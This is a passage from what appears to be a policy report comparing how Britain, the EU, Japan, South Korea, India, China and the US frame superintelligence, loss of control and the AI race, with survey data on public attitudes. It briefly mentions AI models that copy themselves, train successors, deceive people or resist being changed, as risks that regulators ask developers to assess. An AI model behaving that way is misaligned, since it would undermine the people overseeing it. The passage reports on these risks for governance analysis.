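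Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, questioned Burnham at the session and published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne asked whether the labs would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the labs had told him intervention was needed, and suggested that independent experts might work inside them. He did not say that any company had agreed to show outsiders more.

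British law would not help him if the companies refused. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published twelve days earlier by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, identifies ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety. AISI cannot demand access to a model, developers have no general duty to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a release. Controls are also insufficient on training and on use inside a company, the stages at which AI would begin to improve itself.

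In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator, noting that the government had focused on growth. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Byrne in a letter that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

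### The European Union's rules and its change of ambition

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product safety law. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is capable enough to carry systemic risks.

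The fear of losing control of AI appears in the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. One recital repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control". It also warns of models that copy themselves or train other models, in wording that appeared in a code of conduct the G7 countries agreed under Japan's leadership two days before the Bletchley meeting. A model that trains other models is close to recursive self-improvement. The recital credits these concerns to "international approaches", so European lawmakers were openly adopting an idea from elsewhere.

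The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, turned the idea into a procedure. According to CSET, providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must repeat the assessment and add safeguards until every risk is acceptable. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement as a possible cause. This makes the code more specific about self-improving AI than anything the American or Chinese government has asked of companies.

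Companies decide what counts as acceptable but must justify their decision to the Commission's AI Office. They may also decline to sign the code and show another way that they comply with the Act, as Meta did. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the Commission was thinking mainly of providers such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In July 2026 the EU postponed another part of the Act, giving organisations such as hospitals more time to comply. The high-risk duties will now apply from December 2027 for some systems and from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties concerning loss of control, which apply to companies such as OpenAI, stayed in force.

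In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2026) presented AI as part of a vision of an independent Europe whose fate stays "in the hands of Europeans". A year earlier she had called European AI essential to that independence, but she now said that Europe did not need to develop frontier AI to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift. She wanted AI for factories, hospitals and farms. She also warned of self-improving models, saying the heads of the leading companies had told her it was time to slow down on them. The European Commission (2026), in *State of the Union 2026*, promises a meeting with the main frontier laboratories on how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier".

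That phrase came from Dario Amodei's essay, published four days before the speech, and the campaigner Cori Crider complained that von der Leyen had copied his rhetoric almost wholesale. A regulator who cites the companies she regulates as her authority on danger has little basis for her warnings if they change their minds, even if the warnings are correct. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute found von der Leyen unusually direct about the risks, but noted that the EU has not said what it would do if a developer could not show that a system remained under human control.

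### Extinction warnings in European and Californian policy

Earlier, in September 2023, von der Leyen repeated to the European Parliament a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI and Ethics*, cite the speech as evidence that catastrophic narratives are shaping policy and creating political lock-in. They also cite Yoshua Bengio's role as chair of one of the groups that drafted the European code, and SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to write. SB 1047 would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm.

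The paper reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. It found many bold claims with little support, and few authors who considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. It argues that regulators should worry less about the worst imaginable outcome and more about the conditions that would have to hold for it to happen. Its account of policy comes from the introduction, not the review's findings, so the examples have to be judged separately.

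The European example is fairly well supported. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* notes that Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By 2025, providers had to assess loss of control. But ChatGPT had come out in between, and officials could see for themselves that models were becoming more capable. The rules the EU adopted are also much narrower than the warning about extinction. The binding text uses the term "systemic risk", and the code calls for companies to test particular abilities, which they can do without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

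The warning failed at first in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 (Bareis and his co-authors give August). A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure but still counts a model that escapes its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, so part of the idea survived. The paper is least convincing when it argues that Elon Musk's alliance with Trump and venture capitalists' ties to Vance moved existential risk to the centre of policymaking in Washington. Vance has argued against heavy regulation, and Trump calls the warnings a hoax.

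### Japan

Japan's AI promotion law, which parliament passed in May 2025, treats low use of AI as the main problem. A government survey had found that about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. The law created an AI headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, and required it to write a national plan. The cabinet adopted the plan that December, with the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

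Japan's AI law mentions neither superintelligence nor self-improvement, and it contains no fines. Companies must "cooperate" with government policy. If AI violates people's rights, officials may investigate and offer guidance, and they can act under older laws on privacy, copyright or crime. This approach is familiar in Japan, where companies often follow official guidance that no court would enforce, but it would be harder to apply to an American lab with little business there.

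Japan has been more willing to discuss extreme risks abroad than at home. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the code of conduct that European lawmakers drew on. Developers who follow this voluntary code are expected to look out for models that copy themselves or train other models. Japan helped put this form of self-improvement on the international agenda but later left it out of its own law.

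### South Korea

President Lee Jae-myung wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind only the United States and China. In a budget speech in November 2025, he said that a day's delay had put a country a month behind in the industrial age and a year behind in the information age, and would put it a generation behind in the age of AI. The danger he describes is falling behind, and his vision is very close to "atoms for development", with AI in place of reactors.

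The South Korean government is paying for a contest to build a national model, which it wants to perform at least 95% as well as leading foreign models. It chose five teams in 2025. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest search company, partly because Naver had reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen model. The judges wanted every part of the model to be South Korean, even if that meant losing a strong competitor.

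The AI Basic Act took effect that same month. Its full title mentions both developing AI and creating trust, and most of the act is about supporting industry. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and be ready to respond to accidents. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has said it will not impose any for at least the first year.

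The safety duties in South Korea's AI law apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and only if those models meet further conditions. Officials said when the law took effect that no existing model met them all, which meant the duties applied to no developer in the country. The law does not mention superintelligence, although the head of SoftBank had lectured President Lee on the subject a few weeks before it took effect.

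### India

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth of the international meetings that began at Bletchley. It held the meeting in New Delhi and named it the AI Impact Summit. The motto was a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all. One of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, while others dealt with jobs, science, inclusion and access to computing power. Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the choice to the driver. Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the closing declaration, which focused mainly on access and development.

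Indian officials worry that a few foreign companies will own a technology on which everyone depends. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes a related danger, that developing countries may have to live under standards written elsewhere. In response, the Indian government buys time on tens of thousands of advanced chips and rents it to researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price. It also supports models that work in Indian languages.

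In November 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published AI governance guidelines and decided against a separate AI law. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They list loss of control as a risk, alongside malicious use and discrimination, but set no test for it. India has been stricter about deepfakes. Its compulsory rules, like China's, deal with what the public sees. Since February 2026 platforms have had to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order.

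### The five compared

| Government | Goal | Danger named | Main rule | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Growth, with elected governments in control | Cyberattacks, misuse, loss of control; self-improvement since 2026 | No law on frontier AI; voluntary testing | AISI, without legal powers; a Cabinet committee under the prime minister |
| European Union | An independent Europe that profits from AI, whoever builds it | Harm to safety and rights; loss of control; self-improvement | AI Act and its code of practice | The Commission's AI Office; national regulators |
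| Japan | The easiest country in which to develop and use AI | Falling behind; violations of rights | AI promotion law, without fines | AI headquarters under the prime minister |
| South Korea | Third place, behind the US and China | Lateness; unsafe high-impact uses | AI Basic Act, with small fines | Science ministry; a committee under the president |
| India | Cheap access and development | Dependence, exclusion, deepfakes | Voluntary guidelines; compulsory labelling | Electronics and IT ministry |

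The *Chapter 4 companion material* to the book *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk* compares the AI rules of all G20 members. It concludes that they all define AI as a product, service or infrastructure under human direction, and that none governs it as an actor. This is true of the definitions, but it understates how far the European code goes. The code requires a company to ask whether a model deceives people or resists being changed, which nobody asks about an ordinary product.

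### Vision or cost

A government without a leading laboratory might favour safety simply because foreign companies would pay for it. If so, it would probably be strict with foreign developers and lenient with its own firms, and become less strict once it had a developer to protect.

The EU has often behaved this way. In 2026 it delayed duties that fall on European hospitals, banks and manufacturers but kept those that fall mostly on American laboratories. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, when Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany looked like possible champions. Von der Leyen called for slowing frontier AI development in the same speech in which she dropped the goal of leading it.

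Some of this has innocent explanations. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed for high-risk systems were not ready, and a dozen large developers are easier to supervise than many thousands of users. The EU had also passed the high-risk duties knowing that European firms would bear much of the cost, so cost cannot have been its only concern.

Japan, South Korea and India fit the theory less well, because they have no leading laboratory either, yet none of them has made loss of control a priority at home. South Korea may go easy on frontier developers because it expects to have one, and India may feel it cannot risk driving foreign models away. But whether a country sees itself as a future builder or a permanent customer depends on its leaders' vision. Britain and South Korea are both rich countries with good engineers and no frontier company of their own. Burnham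 wants Britain to oversee the race, while Lee wants South Korea to come third in it, so the same rule looks like a heavier burden to Lee than to Burnham.

Britain's record also suggests that cost is not the whole explanation. American firms owned the leading models throughout, but the British government's emphasis on loss of control was strong in 2023, weaker in 2025 and strongest in 2026. The most likely causes of these changes are new ministers and the mood in Washington. Two other likely causes in 2026 were evidence that AI was speeding up its own development and an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham said AI tools had enabled.

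Regulating foreign companies also carries risks for Britain. AISI sees unreleased models because developers let it, and they could stop. Britain has a much smaller market than the EU and would find it harder to insist on access. It may also have a commercial interest, since Byrne's committee thinks the country could become a leading exporter of AI testing. By contrast, warning about loss of control carries little risk for Britain and helps advertise its expertise.

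Cost therefore seems to explain fairly well whom the rules bind, while a government's vision of superintelligence better explains which dangers it names. A British law on what AI companies may do inside their own laboratories would test this better than any speech. Of the five governments, only Britain could apply such a law to a leading developer's headquarters, and Google DeepMind's researchers would be among the first affected.

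## How visions change when they cross borders

Ursula von der Leyen borrowed the phrase "pace the frontier" from Dario Amodei within four days and hardly altered it. American visions of superintelligence change much more on their way into China, because editors leave parts out and translators have to use words that don't quite match the English ones. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) notes that Chinese outlets quickly translate interviews with people like Altman and Bengio, while English-speaking readers seldom follow Chinese debates. Most Americans therefore learn of Chinese arguments, if at all, from a few interpreters.

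### Four American essays in Chinese

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines this editing. Its author, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four American essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter each other from building superintelligence. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of a race between the United States and China. The fourth essay is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*.

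Rivalry between the two countries is a central theme of all four, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay, or about four of just over twenty articles. Some writers made small changes. One account discussed the danger of people using AI to seize power but did not mention that Amodei had the Chinese government in mind, and a headhunting firm changed "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, to "large state entities". Others removed whole passages. AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers on WeChat, shortened the timeline of *AI 2027* so that nothing about China remained. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat.

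The sources kept the warnings about AI itself. About 85% took no position on the essays, and many retold them with some urgency. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it came out and called him "gentle and elegant", although he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. A user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car who are discussing dinner when the front has already gone over a cliff.

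Cutting the references to the Communist Party changes Amodei's argument, because his case for staying ahead depends on the threat from authoritarian rivals. Chinese readers get his reasons for caution but few of his reasons for haste, so he comes across as more consistently worried about safety than he does to American readers.

The fellow thinks that writers and editors mostly made these cuts themselves. All four originals appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and some of the sources openly discussed the passages about China, which an official ban would probably have prevented. Editors may also have thought that readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. The fellow's inference is reasonable, but the texts don't show what the editors had in mind. State censorship can also lead to cuts without a direct order, since editors may delete a paragraph in case a censor objects.

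The study is better evidence about China's technology readers than about its government. The two most popular essays probably reached over a million readers each, but state-affiliated institutions took little notice. AI Frontiers concluded in May 2026 that China had no coherent state-led narrative about such AI, which left room for Western ideas to spread. After the foreign ministry denounced Amodei's next essay in September, editors could hardly keep presenting him as a thinker with no quarrel with China.

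### Terms that do not match

Even a translator who cuts nothing has to settle questions that the English leaves open, or leave open questions that the English settles.

| English term | Usual Chinese | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 超级智能 or 超级人工智能 | 超级智能 is also the translation of Trump's new name for all AI |
| AGI | 通用人工智能 | Can also mean "general-purpose AI", a versatile tool |
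| Intelligence explosion | 智能爆炸; *Qiushi* used 智能爆发 | 智能爆发 can also mean a looser "burst" |
| Recursive self-improvement | 递归自我改进 | Developers often write 自进化 ("self-evolution") or describe the work without either term |
| Safety; security | 安全 (*anquan*) | One word covers both |

The Chinese word for superintelligence has become less clear since Trump's speech. Easy Mandarin News' *Trump Talks About AI* (2026), a text for language learners, translates his "super intelligence" as 超级智能. Yu Huashen's *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), a Sina Finance column, uses the same word for the machine that might destroy humanity. On 29 September, Trump signed an order that made the name official in federal documents and gave officials 60 days to define it. Until they do, 超级智能 in a translated American document is as ambiguous as the English label. The *People's Daily* used a different term in January, 超级人工智能 ("super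 artificial intelligence"), which avoids the problem.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", which causes trouble when translating in both directions. In two successive sentences of the Easy Mandarin News text, UN officials fear *anquan* risks and want technology to serve people in an *anquan* way, which the English version translates as "security risks" and "safely". Yu calls the great powers' contest over AGI an 安全竞赛, and in the next sentence warns that countries may deploy powerful systems before the 安全 defences are ready. The first 安全 means security and the second means safety. A careless translator could call the contest a "safety race", as if countries were competing to be the safest, which is almost the opposite of what Yu fears. Britain's change from an AI Safety Institute to an AI Security Institute is almost invisible in Chinese, because the ordinary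 translation of both names is the same.

Analysts disagree most about the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that it is less loaded than the English term because it suggests a tool with many uses. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, accepts that reading for the 2017 plan but not for the five-year plan of March 2026. The new plan's AI Plus passage does not mention AGI, but another passage tells researchers to "explore" paths to 通用人工智能, and its next sentence promotes 通用大模型, general-purpose large models. Qian is probably right, since planners would not need two names for the same thing. Still, "explore" is a cautious verb in a plan that sets targets for so much else.

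### How Chinese writers describe the American side

Chinese state media can report an American warning quite faithfully when it does not involve China. On 10 September 2026 the website of a state newspaper carried a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers feared uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening, which keeps the researchers' qualification that the threat was not imminent. Within days the same newspaper attacked Amodei, who shared much of the researchers' alarm but had also asked for tighter chip controls on China.

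Later that month, Chinese experts extended the suspicion to everyone in the American debate. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports their view that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to both aim to contain China and preserve American dominance. If they are right, no American sincerely wants AI to be safe. Some American statements invite this reading, because safety advocates often mention China to persuade Washington, and Chinese readers interpret those statements quite differently.

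Other Chinese writers see more of a plan in American policy than Americans do. Mei Yang (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, interprets the new name as a way to separate today's industry, which the government can speed up under the label of AI, from the dangers of "superintelligence", which it can leave to a longer-term safety policy. But Trump's order uses a single name for both current products and future dangers, so it removes the distinction that Mei thinks it creates.

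Mei is more convincing on organisation. On 4 October, a few weeks after calling for an "AI Force", Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence that reports directly to Trump. Mei compares it to the leading groups through which China's top officials coordinate ministries on a priority task. The vision of winning thus has more institutional support than it had in September.

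Jiang Yuhao, a scholar writing in the Chinese journal *Cultural Aspect*, thinks the new name "super intelligence" hides AI's disappointing economic results. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang argues that heavy spending on AI has done little for productivity outside the information technology industry, and that current models can only do explicit, repetitive work. Models that write most of Anthropic's code do more than that, so Jiang's economic argument is the stronger of the two.

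A foreigner who reads only Chinese state newspapers will overestimate Chinese hostility to American ideas about AI. In a Chinese text translated by CSET, a speaker named Zhu complains that independent online media exaggerate American technology and encourage "blind worship" of the United States. That complaint fits the admiring coverage in the AI Frontiers study better than it fits the coverage in the *Global Times*.

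### The claim that China is racing

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people in the American AI industry argue that America should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America must go on. Many of them first admit that they are not experts on China.

The race narrative has prominent supporters. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, name Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner as supporters. Another, according to Thompson's interviews, is the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who thinks a Chinese superintelligence could disable American nuclear forces. The strong version of the narrative is that China wants superintelligence, believes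 the winner will gain lasting power and is hurrying to be first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei says a Chinese lead would be dangerous without explaining in which abilities China would lead, by how much or for how long.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued against this way of talking for almost a decade. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which he wrote with Cave in 2017, looked for other ways to describe the rush to powerful AI, ones that would encourage cooperation. He has since called the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument at length. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. The actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial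 general intelligence* makes the same contrast in its title. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, he and Heeks place more of the responsibility on officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security.

Transformer traces how companies used the story of an AI race with China. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American technology would let Chinese firms get ahead, and in 2024 opponents of California's SB 1047 said the bill would "let China take the lead". OpenAI's advice on the White House's Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

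The claim that China is racing to superintelligence is better judged by evidence about China than by the motives of the people making it, who could profit from it and still be right. The government has not concentrated the country's computing power in one place, which a state programme to build AGI would need. China's planning commission compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through an economy, whereas American strategists often compare it to a weapon. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, thinks Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics instead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that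 China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### The reply: money and laboratories

People who think China is racing point to its spending. The Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for the AI industry, and Alibaba has its own spending plans. But this money also pays for the factory robots and office software that Beijing says it wants. Chip shortages are hard to interpret too. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese practitioners said that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, so developers train their strongest models largely on foreign hardware that they reach through partners abroad. Relying on foreign hardware makes it harder for them to win a race, but the trouble they take to get it suggests that they care about the frontier.

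The companies' own statements are better evidence. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI. Beijing-based Moonshot says its goal is AGI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can reuse American labs' work on alignment and security.

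Counting how often Chinese sources mention AGI is a poor way to judge whether China is racing to build it. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, whose name is not evidence of a race. Word counts can also miss relevant work, which is a more serious mistake. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that feeds records of its agents' work back into training and had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai researchers justified their project by citing the adoption targets of AI Plus. Neither they nor MiniMax used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进), so a search for it would have missed both.

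Many Chinese scientists also expect a different route to AGI. Qian finds that they want a model to act in the physical world through robots, learn from the results and improve, in a repeating cycle that would take much longer than one run entirely in software. Hannas and colleagues describe a similar hope among developers in Wuhan. Qian notes that this vision suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, just as the software explosion suits one with many chips and fewer factories. Each side is therefore likely to overlook progress that doesn't resemble its own plan.

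Current evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI and have begun to automate their research, but they trail the American leaders and have less money and fewer chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that China is not racing described these companies better in 2025 than it does now, but it still holds for the government, which funds AGI research without organising the country around it. He is also right to reject the core of the race narrative, since there is little sign that either the companies or the government expect the first to reach AGI to dominate everyone else permanently. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

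The fiction could become true, as Ó hÉigeartaigh himself warns, if Chinese leaders hear it from Washington often enough to act on it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

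## How visions affect how risky people think AI is

Few people read action plans or Party journals. Most learn what AI might become from the news, politicians or using it, so a vision of superintelligence can change how dangerous they think AI is only if it reaches them in one of these ways. Newspapers are the easiest source to study because researchers can count what they print.

### Hopes and fears in the newspapers

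*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* (2025) compares newspapers in Britain, the United States, China and India. Its coding scheme comes from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who identified four hopes in stories about intelligent machines, each of which can turn into a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people longer, healthier lives | Inhumanity: people lose what makes them human |
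| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: AI satisfies people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns that power against its owners |

Cave and Dihal had used the scheme to interpret stories. The newspaper study used it to count how often each hope and fear appeared, and added topic modelling, in which a computer finds groups of words that tend to occur together. British and American newspapers leaned towards the fears, especially lost jobs and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian newspapers leaned towards hopes of technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. According to a summary of the study, coverage in all four countries mostly treated technology as a force that brings salvation or ruin by itself, much as Barkett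 found in the essays of Altman and Amodei.

These results fit the idea that national visions show up in newspapers. But lost jobs belong under obsolescence, misinformation fits none of the four fears well, and loss of control, which belongs under uprising, was not a main theme in British and American coverage. So a more dystopian press is not necessarily more worried about superintelligence. Chinese newspapers also answer to the Party, so their optimistic coverage is better evidence of what the state wants readers to hope for than of what readers actually hope for.

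American news coverage may also be negative in general, not just about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, all published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models judged each article's tone and extracted its moral. About 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 41%.

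North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. That adjustment may be too large, because a journalist who fears AI will write a negative article about it. The comparison with other subjects does not have this problem. The study also covers only English-language outlets, and those in China write largely for foreigners. Still, the study gives good reason to think that most of the difference in caution comes from journalistic habit and a smaller part is specific to AI.

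### What people in different countries say

The widest recent survey is by the polling company Ipsos (2026), which questioned 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It asked them whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence" made them excited, made them nervous, and had more benefits than drawbacks. The fourth column below shows the share who were excited minus the share who were nervous.

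| Country | Excited | Nervous | Difference | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | +43 | 85% |
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | +34 | 67% |
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 | 80% |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 | 50% |
| Germany | 37% | 41% | −4 | 37% |
| France | 33% | 49% | −16 | 38% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | −31 | 38% |
| Britain | 29% | 62% | −33 | 38% |

None of these questions is about superintelligence or loss of control, and a person can like a translation app and still fear an AI that designs its successor. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is limited in a similar way because it asked how people felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and several thousand more in the United States. The median share across countries who were more concerned than excited was 34%. The share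 was about half in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. The survey did not include China.

Public First, a British research firm, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their worries for the next five years. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security.

Public opinion on AI fits the government's vision well in China and South Korea, where leaders promise prosperity through AI and most people are excited about it. The fit is poor in the United States, where the president promises to win the race but nearly two-thirds of the public are nervous. The American vision of winning has budgets and agencies behind it, and leaders perform it in public, but it is not "collectively held", which Jasanoff's definition requires.

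Public nervousness about AI is more closely related to a country's language than to its government's policy. The seven most nervous countries in the Ipsos survey are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, India, Ireland and Britain. English is a main or official language in all seven, so their newspapers can print American warnings without translating them. Their governments range from alarmed to dismissive about AI risk. Warnings may therefore spread through a shared press more easily than official visions do. However, these countries (apart from India) also have similar economies and perhaps similarly pessimistic journalists, which could explain the pattern instead.

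The release of ChatGPT may also have affected how risky people think AI is. In every country Ipsos has tracked, nervousness about AI is higher than it was in 2022, and almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause both came out in that interval. The survey results can't separate their effects, but many more people tried ChatGPT than read the letter.

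### Why China and India look so optimistic

Indians were among the most excited and the most nervous about AI in the Ipsos survey. They may have mixed feelings, or they may tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer offers. They were also the most likely to agree that they trusted other people not to discriminate. If a habit of agreeing raises excitement and nervousness equally, subtracting nervousness from excitement removes its effect. India then falls level with Japan, while China and South Korea stay well ahead. The subtraction is crude, but it suggests that India's optimism partly reflects how Ipsos asks its questions.

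Ipsos interviews people mostly online, and its Chinese sample has a larger share of city dwellers, graduates and well-off people than the population. Ipsos finds that people with higher incomes are the most positive about AI, so the survey probably makes China look more optimistic than it is.

Pew also used different methods in different countries, interviewing Indians face to face, telephoning people in South Korea, Japan and most of Europe, and surveying Americans mostly online. People tend to give more agreeable answers to an interviewer than on an online form, which makes comparisons between India and the United States doubtful. This problem doesn't affect the gap between South Korea and Italy, because Pew telephoned people in both.

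Survey respondents hiding their views is a particular worry in China. Robinson and Tannenberg measured this in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019) with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Half of the participants see an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with it. Direct questions overstated support for the Chinese government by about 25 percentage points. Feelings about AI products are much less sensitive, though the state has made AI a national programme. Even a 25-point error would account for only half of the 50-point gap in excitement between China and the United States.

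People in poorer countries are generally more excited about AI, but within a country, richer people are more excited. Ipsos suggests that excitement depends on whether people want to protect what they have or change it, and finds that people in the more excited countries tend to expect AI to improve their national economy. Chinese people who have seen their incomes rise along with new technology have reason to expect this regardless of what the State Council publishes. But people in South Korea and Singapore are also excited, and both countries are rich, so income cannot be the whole explanation.

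Trust in government might explain more. Pew Research Center found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, while 44% of Americans did and 47% did not. But only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, so many were probably expressing general confidence in their government. In the United States, which had a Republican president at the time, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI.

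Only 36% of South Koreans in the Ipsos survey trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, about the same as in the United States (34%) and half the share in China (73%). Trust in companies therefore doesn't explain South Korean attitudes toward AI. South Koreans seem to want what AI offers without trusting the companies that offer it, which is compatible with a national vision in which the greatest danger is being late to AI.

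### What researchers in different countries expect

The best-known survey of AI researchers by region doesn't support the idea that Chinese optimism also reflects doubt that AI will become very powerful. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 30 years for a 50% chance of this, while those with one from North America gave 74. The medians for the two largest national groups were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The survey is ten years old, and many of the Chinese graduates worked abroad, but the researchers who grew up with the more hopeful vision of AI also expected it to arrive much sooner.

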